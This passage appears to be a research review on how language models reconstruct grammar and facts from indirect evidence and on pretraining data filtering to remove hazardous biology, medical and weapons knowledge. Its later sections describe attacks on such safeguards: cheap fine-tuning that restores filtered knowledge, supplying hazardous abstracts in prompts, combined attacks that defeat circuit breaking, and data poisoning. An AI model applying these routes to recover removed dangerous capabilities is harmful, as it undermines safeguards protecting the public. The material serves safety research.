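Sentences about giving also show how much it matters whether a model sees contrary evidence or none. English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, saying "gave it to the boy who had signed up for the class" rather than "gave the boy who had signed up for the class it". *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on several versions of an 88-million-word text and measured how strongly the lengths of the two phrases predicted each model's preferred order.

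| Datives in the training text | Strength of the short-first preference (correlation) |
|---|---|
| Left as they were | 0.43 |
| Each one given in both orders | 0.33 |
| All deleted | 0.24 |
| All put in the opposite order | About zero |

Reversing the datives left the model with thousands of examples of the wrong order, which were enough to cancel the preference. Deleting the datives only weakened it. The deletion missed some datives, but Yao and colleagues estimated how many and added reversed ones to offset them. They also deleted all sentences in which two phrases follow the verb in a similar way, such as "sprayed the paint on the wall", and the preference was still 0.22.

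The remaining preference seems to come from a general tendency in English to put short phrases early. When Yao and colleagues reordered the rest of the text to put long phrases first, the preference for short-first datives faded. It reversed when they also moved the main word of each phrase to the end. A model trained without datives had in effect applied the ordering patterns in the rest of its training text to a construction it had hardly seen. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that models can even learn constructions that are entirely absent from their training data.

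### Larger models

The experiments that changed the training text all used models with little more than 100 million parameters. Each change requires training new models. Leong and Linzen trained 125 for the deletions and substitutions alone, and each took two days. For larger models, researchers usually have to compare published models with human ratings and cannot control the training text.

In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) made this comparison for 14 models and 80 verbs of giving and telling, including *donate*. The correlation between the models' preferences and people's was 0.61 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.83 for LLaMA-2 70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters. In the Pythia models, which all trained on the same data, the correlation rose steadily from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion. Larger models therefore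 seem to learn the same kind of restriction and match people more closely. However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and is much weaker than current models.

It is less clear whether preemption explains the pattern, as Guo and colleagues claim it does. In their main experiment on this question, they further trained the smallest GPT-2 on text in which the accepted wording for certain verbs was three times as frequent. The gap in probability between the accepted and unaccepted wordings then widened. Wang and colleagues object that the gap would widen even if the accepted wording became more probable and the probability of the unaccepted one stayed the same. They add that GPT-2 had learned which wordings to avoid before the experiment, so further training can't show how it learned this.

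### Improbable or ungrammatical?

Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a sentence's probability and its grammaticality are different things. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very improbable sentence when Chomsky made it up, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical, and they reject the same words in reverse order. If a language model only estimates probabilities, it might give "One hour was lasted by the meeting" a low score just because the sentence is improbable, as it might for a grammatical sentence about pelicans in the laundry.

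Critics of language models as theories of grammar take this view. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, quote Roni Katzir's claim that the distinction is "entirely foreign" to such models. Evelina Leivada and colleagues add that people can judge a sentence on its own. If a model's probabilities reflected grammaticality, they argue, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones, and researchers would not need to compare matched pairs.

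Hu and colleagues reply with a simple model of how sentences come about. A speaker has a message m, which has some probability P(m), and usually expresses it grammatically but occasionally makes an error, with a small probability ε. The log-probability of the grammatical sentence is then approximately log P(m). For a version with one error it is approximately

log P(m) + log ε + a constant.

The two sentences in a matched pair share a message, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the effect of the error. The difference can therefore be informative even though neither score means much by itself. Without matching, an ungrammatical sentence with a likely message can easily score higher than a grammatical one with an unlikely message. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

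The theory also explains why no probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and long sentences have very low probabilities, so any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones. Adjusting for length only partly helps. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with five scoring methods, some of which corrected for length or for rare words. Given a random grammatical sentence and a random ungrammatical one, the best method would score the grammatical one higher only about three times in four. On matched pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time, a smaller advantage than one might expect from the theory.

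Another prediction was better supported. In matched English and Chinese pairs, the difference between a model's two scores tended to be larger where people saw a larger difference in acceptability. This supports using measures like the passive drop.

According to Hu and colleagues, asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical is not a good alternative, because its answer also depends on whether it has learned what "grammatical" means. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, instead examined the internal representations of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A model represents each sentence as a long list of numbers. Li and Kim averaged these lists separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then used the difference between the averages to classify new sentences one at a time.

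They derived the classifier from sentences in linguistics publications and tested it on 67 sets of sentences from another collection, each set covering one point of grammar. It clearly beat chance on 13% of the sets in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. To check whether it was only detecting probability, they built new classifiers from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A classifier that relied on probability would have failed on other sentences, but accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points in any model.

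This is good evidence that larger models, at least, represent something closer to grammaticality than to plain probability. The separation isn't complete, since the classifiers also responded to some differences in plausibility and similar properties. A model could also contain this information without using it much to predict the next word. And many of the test sentences break general rules, such as subject-verb agreement. A model could represent those violations well without clearly representing whether a particular verb has a passive.

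These arguments don't address the problem that filtered text creates for the scores. Hu and colleagues assume that speakers usually express their messages grammatically and that errors are about equally likely whatever the message. A filter that removes grammatical passives makes the text unrepresentative of what speakers say. When Leong and Linzen deleted nearly all sentences like "The vase was dropped", the models' scores for the passive fell, even though such sentences were still grammatical in English. A low score in a matched pair can therefore reflect either a rule of English or the filtering. To investigate whether deletion does more than lower a probability, one could apply Li and Kim's classifier to models like these and see whether it places the deleted passives with the ungrammatical sentences.

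## How models reconstruct what was left out

When Yao and colleagues deleted almost every dative from the training text, their models' preference for putting shorter phrases first weakened but did not disappear, because the rest of English shows a similar tendency. Many filters probably leave such traces, since the people who wrote the remaining text knew the grammar or facts that the filter removed, and that knowledge shaped what they wrote. A model can sometimes learn from the remaining text what the deleted text would have taught it.

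### Learning a construction without examples

In filtered-corpus training, researchers delete every example they can find of a construction, train a new model on the remaining text and test it on the construction. Abhinav Patil and colleagues did this in 2024 for 15 points of English grammar. They tested the models with BLiMP, a collection of matched sentence pairs. In the pair "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", for example, a model should give the first sentence the higher probability. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a follow-up by William Dai and colleagues at Yale, reports that the deletions generally hurt performance only modestly.

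Some of Patil's filters left the task easy. The filter for *this* and *those*, for instance, removed these words only before nouns that appear in the test, so a model could still read "those products" in training before judging "those horses". Other filters removed the whole construction, so models must have learned the grammar from different sentences, but the experiment could not show which ones.

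Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, looked for the sentences that help models learn one rare construction, "a beautiful five days", which is odd because *a* normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 examples in a text of 100 million words, or about one in every 4,700 utterances, and trained models with and without them. To pass a test, a model had to score the correct phrase above four altered versions. One swapped the adjective and the number ("a five beautiful days"), and each of the others lacked the article, the adjective or the number. Guessing would pass 6.25% of the tests. Models trained on the full text passed 70%, and models trained without the examples passed 47%.

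The search could have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald tested whether a few leftover ones would matter. They added 300 examples of a scrambled construction to the text, and the models' scores on that construction hardly changed. They also trained models on text in which every example had the scrambled order "five beautiful a days" instead of "a beautiful five days". Those models passed only 37% of the tests on the scrambled order, a lower score than other models got on the real construction without seeing any examples of it.

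English speakers accept "a beautiful five days" but dislike "a blue five pencils", because "beautiful" can describe the five days as a group, whereas "blue" describes each pencil separately. Models trained without any examples of this construction also picked up the restriction. They had evidently learned something from other sentences about which adjectives can describe a group.

Misra and Mahowald looked for those sentences by deleting related constructions as well. Removing expressions like "a few days" made the correct phrases less probable, as did removing sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. Another deletion, which made numbers as common as adjectives after *a* and *an*, also had a large effect. Adjectives normally outnumber numbers there by nearly 15 to one. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did less harm. Removing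 phrases such as "the usual forty dollars" made almost no difference, even though they look closest to the missing construction. All these deletions mattered much less when the text still contained direct examples.

### Ranking the training sentences

Misra and Mahowald could test only the sources of support they had thought of. Dai and colleagues instead ranked all 2.4 million sentences of a Wikipedia text by how much each one contributed to a model's grammar. They used influence functions, which estimate from a single trained model how its grammar would change if a given sentence were left out of training. This avoids training a new model for each sentence.

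The calculation starts with a measure of how well the model handles one point of grammar. For each matched pair, the margin m is the log-probability of the good sentence minus that of the bad one, and the loss is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

Pairs that the model already judges confidently have little effect on the ranking. A pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−m), where m is the margin. This weight is 0.5 when the model has no preference and about 0.05 when the margin is 3.

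Let q be the gradient of this grammar loss with respect to the model's parameters, and let g be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on one sentence. Each is a list of numbers, one for every parameter. If the two lists point in similar directions, a training step that makes the sentence more probable also improves the grammar. Removing the sentence from a text of N sentences should therefore raise the grammar loss by approximately

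(1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹g,

where H describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, since the parameters can move further there. For a model with 67 million parameters, H is far too large to compute exactly, so Dai and colleagues used an approximation. They also divided each score by a measure of the size of g, to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking.

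They then used Patil's filters to set aside the direct examples, and called the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, the indirect evidence for that point of grammar. To test the ranking, they trained new models without these sentences and compared them with models trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. They measured accuracy on pairs that had not been used in the ranking.

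The table gives results for six of the 15 points of grammar, averaged over five models with different starting values. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many of the 60,000 most influential sentences were direct examples, which the researchers then set aside.

| Preferred wording | Full text | Random sentences removed | Indirect evidence removed | Direct examples in the top 60,000 |
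|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dress crumples", not "The dresses crumples" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 18.7% |
| "are insulted by Tina", not "are smiled by Tina" | 86.9% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 12.7% |
| "that grocery store", not "that grocery stores" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 3.8% |
| "more than 5 forks", not "at least 5 forks", after "No man has revealed" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill would ever complain" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 1.0% |
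| "It's herself who Karen criticized", not "It's herself who criticized Karen" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | under 0.1% |

Removing the indirect evidence lowered scores more than removing random sentences did, for every point of grammar and in every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It tended to be largest where the original models were weakest. A score of 6.3% is much worse than guessing, so those models preferred the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has barely learned a construction, removing the evidence may only shift its preferences among the stock phrases from which BLiMP builds its sentences.

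Direct examples made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and 34.1% at most. But they were much more common near the top of the ranking than in the text as a whole, so their small share does not mean that a typical direct example matters less than a typical indirect one. For sentences like "There aren't many lights", direct examples made up 90 of the top 100 but only 15% of the top 60,000.

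For five points of grammar, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 direct examples, which did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But the comparison favours the indirect evidence, because they chose it for its influence and the direct examples at random. In some cases, most of the direct examples also stayed in the text.

The influential sentences resembled the tests mainly in structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models with a test sentence about patients who "didn't investigate themselves". In both, the reflexive has to agree with a noun some distance away. For the 11 points of grammar where the comparison was possible, the indirect evidence met the structural conditions in Patil's filters a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. Its vocabulary matched the tests only slightly better than the vocabulary of random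 sentences did. When the researchers removed the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the tests, accuracy usually changed little.

Some of the evidence counted as indirect is almost direct. For example, "those products" counts as indirect only because the filter's word list didn't include *products*. Nobody checked by hand how many such cases there were. This problem affects filters that use word lists the most.

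The damage was also fairly specific. Removing the evidence for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, and accuracy on others by a median of 0.3. In principle, a developer who wanted a gap in a model's knowledge to last could therefore use influence functions to find the supporting text and delete that too. Ranking the sentences took 190 GPU-hours, compared with about 5,700 for training the 275 models. But these models were small, and a developer would first need a reliable test for what they wanted to remove.

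### Facts that no document states

Developers who filter dangerous subjects usually worry more about facts than grammar. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could work out a censored fact from hints scattered over many documents. They further trained finished OpenAI models, mainly GPT-3.5, on hints about a fact that no single document stated.

In one task, the documents gave distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The place was Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers did the same for four other cities, with about 5,000 examples for each, and added some error to the distances so that the models could not simply match them to memorised figures. They then asked which city the name stood for, without showing the models any distances or letting them reason in writing. On average,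 GPT-3.5 gave the right city 56% of the time. When the question was about food and the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

Other tasks hid a mathematical function behind a random name. Models that had seen only its inputs and outputs could often write out a definition, and could work backwards from an output to an input. One task gave no name and drew each example from one of two functions. The models were better than the baseline at identifying the pair, but still did poorly.

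These tests made reconstruction easier than it would be after filtering. GPT-3.5's pretraining data included a great deal about Paris, including its country and its food, so the model only had to connect a new name to facts it had already learned. If a filter removes a subject from pretraining, the model may have no existing knowledge to connect the hints to. The hints were also concentrated in a special dataset, whereas in pretraining they would be spread among billions of unrelated sentences. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. That judgement may no longer hold, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, and current models are far stronger than either.

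In later experiments, models drew conclusions about themselves as well as about facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose the risky option in a series of decisions. When asked about their behaviour, the models could describe themselves as risky, although their training data contained only choices. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in other ways as though it were living in the nineteenth century.

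Models can also learn which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises work in which some sources made claims that fitted the rest of the training data and others made claims that conflicted with it. The models absorbed more from the reliable sources. Filtering out every statement about a source's reliability would not necessarily prevent this.

All these experiments added evidence to models after ordinary pretraining. They show how readily a model extends a narrow set of examples to a broader idea it already has, which is one way of filling a gap, but they don't measure how often models recover what a filter removed from pretraining.

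### Where reconstruction fails

Even in grammar, the results are uneven. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Xiulin Yang (not the Yang of the Tolerance Principle), Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested constructions that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar. They trained models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by age five, with and without the rare sentences that show the right rule directly.

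One test concerned reflexives, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", where *himself* would be wrong. Models without direct examples were right 52.8% of the time after 10 million words, 57.6% after 30 million and 65.1% after 50 million. Models with direct examples were right 53.4%, 57.3% and 62.1% of the time. The models seem to have learned what they did about reflexives from other sentences.

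Direct examples also made little difference for questions like "Will the man who did read the book leave?", but here the models had learned almost nothing. Speakers form this question by moving *will* to the front, although *did* comes first in the statement "The man who did read the book will leave." After 50 million words of training, the models scored 53.8% without direct examples and 54.1% with them, when guessing would score 50%. In such a case, filtering out the examples can appear harmless only because the models had learned so little from them. Children consistently get these questions right by about age four and a half.

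In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) controlled the evidence more tightly by adding sentences with invented words to a text of 16 million words. For example, a model might have to learn that *wug* refers to a woman, and so give "Wug has devoted herself" a higher probability than "Wug has devoted himself". The added evidence could be the correct test sentence itself, a sentence with the same structure, such as "Wug is painting herself", or one with a different structure, such as "Wug judges her work". The researchers varied the number of added sentences from none to 100.

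Reading the test sentences themselves generally helped. Sentences with the same structure but other words helped for only about half of the seven points of grammar, and not for gender. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped, and in one case they made the models worse. "Every lion hunts what no prey can wug" shows that *wug* takes an object, because *what* is its object. But the invented verb came last in all such sentences, and the models appear to have learned its position instead of its grammar. The more of these sentences they read, the more they preferred sentences in which nothing followed the verb.

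These models were very small, and the invented words gave them unusually little information because each word was a single symbol with no recognisable parts. When Oba and colleagues used more natural invented nouns with a plural *-s*, the models mostly scored above 80% on tests of singular and plural before reading any sentences containing those nouns. The endings let the models apply a pattern they had learned from other nouns.

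Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2026), report that models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not adequately learn some more complex patterns. In English one can say "the book that Ann bought and Bill read", where both verbs lack an object, but not "the book that Ann bought and Bill read the newspaper". Similarly, "the report that Ann filed without reading" is fine, but "the report that Ann filed the letter without reading" is not. One of the models improved considerably when the researchers added examples to its training text. It could evidently learn much more about the patterns, so the ordinary text had probably given it too little evidence.

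Much larger models do well on many related tests. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every set of sentences in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Its training text presumably included many direct examples, and perhaps linguistics papers discussing them, so the result doesn't show that larger models are better at reconstruction.

### What makes a gap recoverable

A model can fill a gap correctly only if the remaining text determines the answer. A city's location can be worked out from its distances to known places, because two distances narrow it to at most two points on the globe and a third usually settles which. An unlisted telephone number can't be worked out from other text. Grammar contains both kinds of information. The word order in "a beautiful five days" follows largely from patterns found throughout English, but the lack of a passive for *resemble* is a fact about that one verb. A model that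 judged *resemble* by its near-synonyms *match* and *mirror* would wrongly conclude that its passive was acceptable. Generalising from related text can therefore lead a model to fill in something that was missing because a rule excluded it.

The amount of related text matters too. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, models read the results of individual coin flips and had to judge how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Variety also helps. When Misra and Mahowald gave models 1,224 examples of "a beautiful five days" and similar phrases, the models whose examples used a wider range of words generally handled new phrases better. The wrong kind of text may help little, however much of it there is. Yang and colleagues found that models trained on Wikipedia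 did badly with *wanna*, which formal writing almost never contains.

Long chains of inference are harder, at least for models that cannot write down their reasoning. GPT-3.5 could often define a hidden function, but when it had to apply one hidden function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%. The question about food in City 50337 also took two steps, but the model had already learned the second step, linking the place to its food, in pretraining. Current models can usually write out intermediate steps, so these results probably understate what they could infer.

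Practical knowledge often combines general principles with particular details. Many documents on neighbouring subjects will state or imply the principles, so a model may still learn them after one subject is deleted from its training data. An exact quantity found by trial and error and recorded in only a few documents is much easier to keep from the model.

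## Removing a body of knowledge from the training data

The passive of *drop* is easy to define, and a program can find nearly every example of it, but a dangerous subject has no clear boundary. Facts that would help someone misuse a virus also appear in papers on vaccines and disease control, so anyone filtering out the subject has to decide how much ordinary medicine to remove with it. Researchers also avoid experimenting with the most dangerous material, which small models could do little with anyway, and use stand-ins such as a published test of risky biology, medicine as a whole, or Wikipedia's biology articles.

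### A filter for hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on another 50 billion in a final stage with extra scientific text and question-and-answer material. The researchers repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model was trained on the same amount of text.

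To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, and kept a list of 6,178. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, including 92% of the web pages, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected those whose content looked hazardous. Because a quick text search cleared most documents, building and running the filter added only 0.83% to the computation that training required.

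In a test set, the word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strictest filter did not use the classifier and discarded every document the list flagged.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, none of it dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately, as Leong and Linzen scored sentences, and took the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice, so the model never saw the options together.

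The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column averages the general knowledge test with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list for web pages, both stages for the final text | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
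| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored near chance on the second version of the test. When the test showed the options, they still scored roughly ten points above chance, probably because they had learned general tricks for picking plausible answers. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered model and the unfiltered one by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the filtered model's low score.

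Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. The best filtered model had a higher average score, but almost all of the difference came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The higher average is therefore poor evidence that filtering improves models.

Chen and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found a much smaller effect. Their model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filter removed a third of that. Scores on harmless chemistry and biology, prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment had limited room to show an effect. Chen and colleagues also chose a filtering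 threshold that spared harmless abilities, and a stricter one might have lowered the hazardous-knowledge score further.

### Documents or tokens

An article about growing vegetables without soil may mention in passing that the method protects against *E. coli*. A document filter has to discard the whole article or keep the sentence about bacteria. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried filtering individual tokens instead, aiming to remove medicine but keep the neighbouring subject of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

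To find examples of medical tokens, the researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. A token next to a medical one was also labelled if it activated at least one feature, even weakly, so that the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Running this method on a whole training set would have taken far too much computation, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

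Rathi and Radford treated flagged tokens in two ways. Suppose a page contains "The nurse gave her amoxicillin and sent her home", and the classifier flags *amoxicillin*. Under loss masking, the model is not trained to predict that word, but the word stays in the text the model uses to predict "and sent her home", so the model may still learn something about what amoxicillin is. Under removal, a marker replaces the word and shows the model only that something is missing.

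Token filters did less damage to a model's ability in biology than document filters that removed the same amount of medical ability. Rathi and Radford measured the loss of medical ability by working out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, document filtering was equivalent to dividing the computation by about 30, and token removal was equivalent to dividing it by more than 7,000.

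The 7,000-fold reduction in computation corresponds to only about an 84-fold reduction in model size. Computation in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, because larger models were also trained on proportionally more text. With token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 22 million parameters. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 330 million.

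These comparisons measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it answers questions. The filtered models also scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Both kinds of filter became more effective as models grew, by Rathi and Radford's measure. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models that predict the building blocks of proteins the way language models predict words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

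"More effective" here means that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size widens as the models grow, though the filtered models may still improve. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' tests, models ranked mutations in viral proteins by their effects, and the researchers measured how well the rankings correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.20 without filtering and by 0.07 with it. On other proteins, the filtered models gained as much as the unfiltered ones. The largest filtered model would still be a better tool for misuse than the smallest.

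The effect also varied widely around the average, depending on the virus family. At the largest model size, one family accounted for more than three-quarters of the damage to predictions of viral proteins. Some other families in the mutation tests showed almost no effect.

### Errors in the labels

Models can learn from the small amount of data that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, a few of which quoted bits of French, and could then get it to produce some basic French. To test how much filtering errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, so that the filter kept more medical tokens and removed more harmless ones. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

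Lowering a bad classifier's threshold could partly make up for its errors. The stricter filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of everything else, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. Models trained this way performed somewhat worse in all areas.

A classifier's test score can also be a poor guide to how well it filters real training data. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on documents that a language model had written to be clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag, just ahead of a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so one filter combined it with the smaller model in two steps. The model trained on the resulting data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered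 data. The small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed too much from the invented test documents. Training a model on the filtered text is a more reliable test, but it costs far more.

Shilov and colleagues argue that accurate labels will matter more as models grow. They cite research on deliberately planted text, which found that it takes roughly the same number of bad documents to influence a model whatever its size. Larger models usually train on more text, so a filter with a fixed error rate will let more bad documents through. This seems to conflict with the trend Rathi and Radford found, but their largest model was tiny by current standards, and they warn that the trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous skill from a few examples.

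### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues propose leaving the unwanted text in the training data and controlling where the model stores what it learns from that text. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and delete that part after training. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, sorts the training text into three groups and treats each group differently.

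When the model trains on text that a classifier has confidently flagged, it uses the whole network to make predictions, but only the reserved parameters are updated. On text that the classifier confidently judges harmless, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to predict without them. All other text, including material that the classifier should have flagged but missed, trains the whole network as usual.

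Shilov and colleagues found that little of the knowledge in the missed documents spread to the rest of the network. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, as if less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining parameters. With a filter that missed the same stories, they would have trained the whole network on all 144 million tokens.

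This probably happens because the labelled stories train the reserved parameters to handle Spanish. An unlabelled Spanish story then changes those parameters more than an English story does, which Shilov and colleagues confirmed by measuring the gradients. Leakage also fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, but articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science also contain a lot of biology. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one removed all four subjects. Among models that did equally well on other topics, the one trained with the new method was worse at biology than either filtered model. Reserving the parameters slowed general learning by 5% or 6%.

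The method also has a practical advantage because one training run produces two models, a complete one for trusted users such as medical researchers and one without the reserved parameters for everyone else. But all the evidence comes from measuring how well very small models predict text. Nobody has shown that the method would remove a dangerous skill from a model capable enough to use that skill.

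### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well an open-weight model would resist retraining by training their own models on the missing subject, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of papers on hazardous biology. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected only in post-training.

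Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Circuit breaking evidently hid knowledge that the model still had. The filtered models would have had to learn the subject, which they couldn't do from articles on other topics.

Undoing the filter costs little. Maiwald and colleagues assume that those 10,000 steps are enough to restore what the filter removed, and estimate that they would cost less than $100. Restoring the largest of their own protein models took $47 to $79 of computer time. Both estimates assume that somebody already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting this text will be the main obstacle, and note that the biology test they used and its companion datasets cost over $200,000 to make. A collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.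 If they are right, the filter's protection depends on how hard the missing text is to find, and is weakest when an attacker can download it.

In other experiments, models needed much less or much more text to recover, depending on what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. The model then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Some of this gain probably came from learning the style of journal articles, which the unfiltered model had not seen much of either. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, where the retraining text had the same style as the original, the model trained without biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up, well over half of the roughly 137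 million that the filter had removed.

Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave on the missing subject. To supply one, they used some of the discarded medical documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step on these documents, making each word in them less probable instead of more. Retraining the model then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The model still predicted general text about as well, though its predictions for biology text worsened slightly more than under filtering.

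This gives the model examples marked as wrong, which Baker's child lacks. But the model learns only that certain words are improbable in certain places, not what to produce instead. When Glarou and Jaggi tried specifying an alternative, for instance by training the model to treat all words as equally likely in medical text, the protection was weaker for the same loss of general ability.

In addition to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on documents with false claims about hazardous biology. They hoped that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to retrain than one with no beliefs on the subject. The false documents made little difference to retraining, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models recognise plausible answers.

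### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can use the missing information without retraining if the information fits in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. An expert would know the answers without help, but anyone else would find the questions hard without the abstract and easy with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

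The filtered models used the information as soon as they had it, which suggests that they had simply lacked it and had not learned that it was forbidden. However, the test was not a fair measure of their willingness to use it, because its format offered no way to decline and the models had no refusal training.

Circuit breaking did better here than filtering. Models protected by it tended to answer incorrectly even when given the abstract, because the method interferes with processing the subject. The two methods worked well together against single attacks, but every model's protection failed when the researchers combined the attacks by first retraining the model on hazardous biology and then giving it the abstract.

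A model with a search tool can fetch such abstracts itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same tool, so the model would add little. That is a fair point about looking up a fact, but it is weaker for tasks that require finding and combining many documents, where a capable model could save a person a great deal of work. Rathi and Radford think removing the knowledge still has one advantage, because a model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives monitoring systems more text to examine.

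The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only vetted scientists access to a database of the missing material. The company could then use the same filtered model for them and everyone else.

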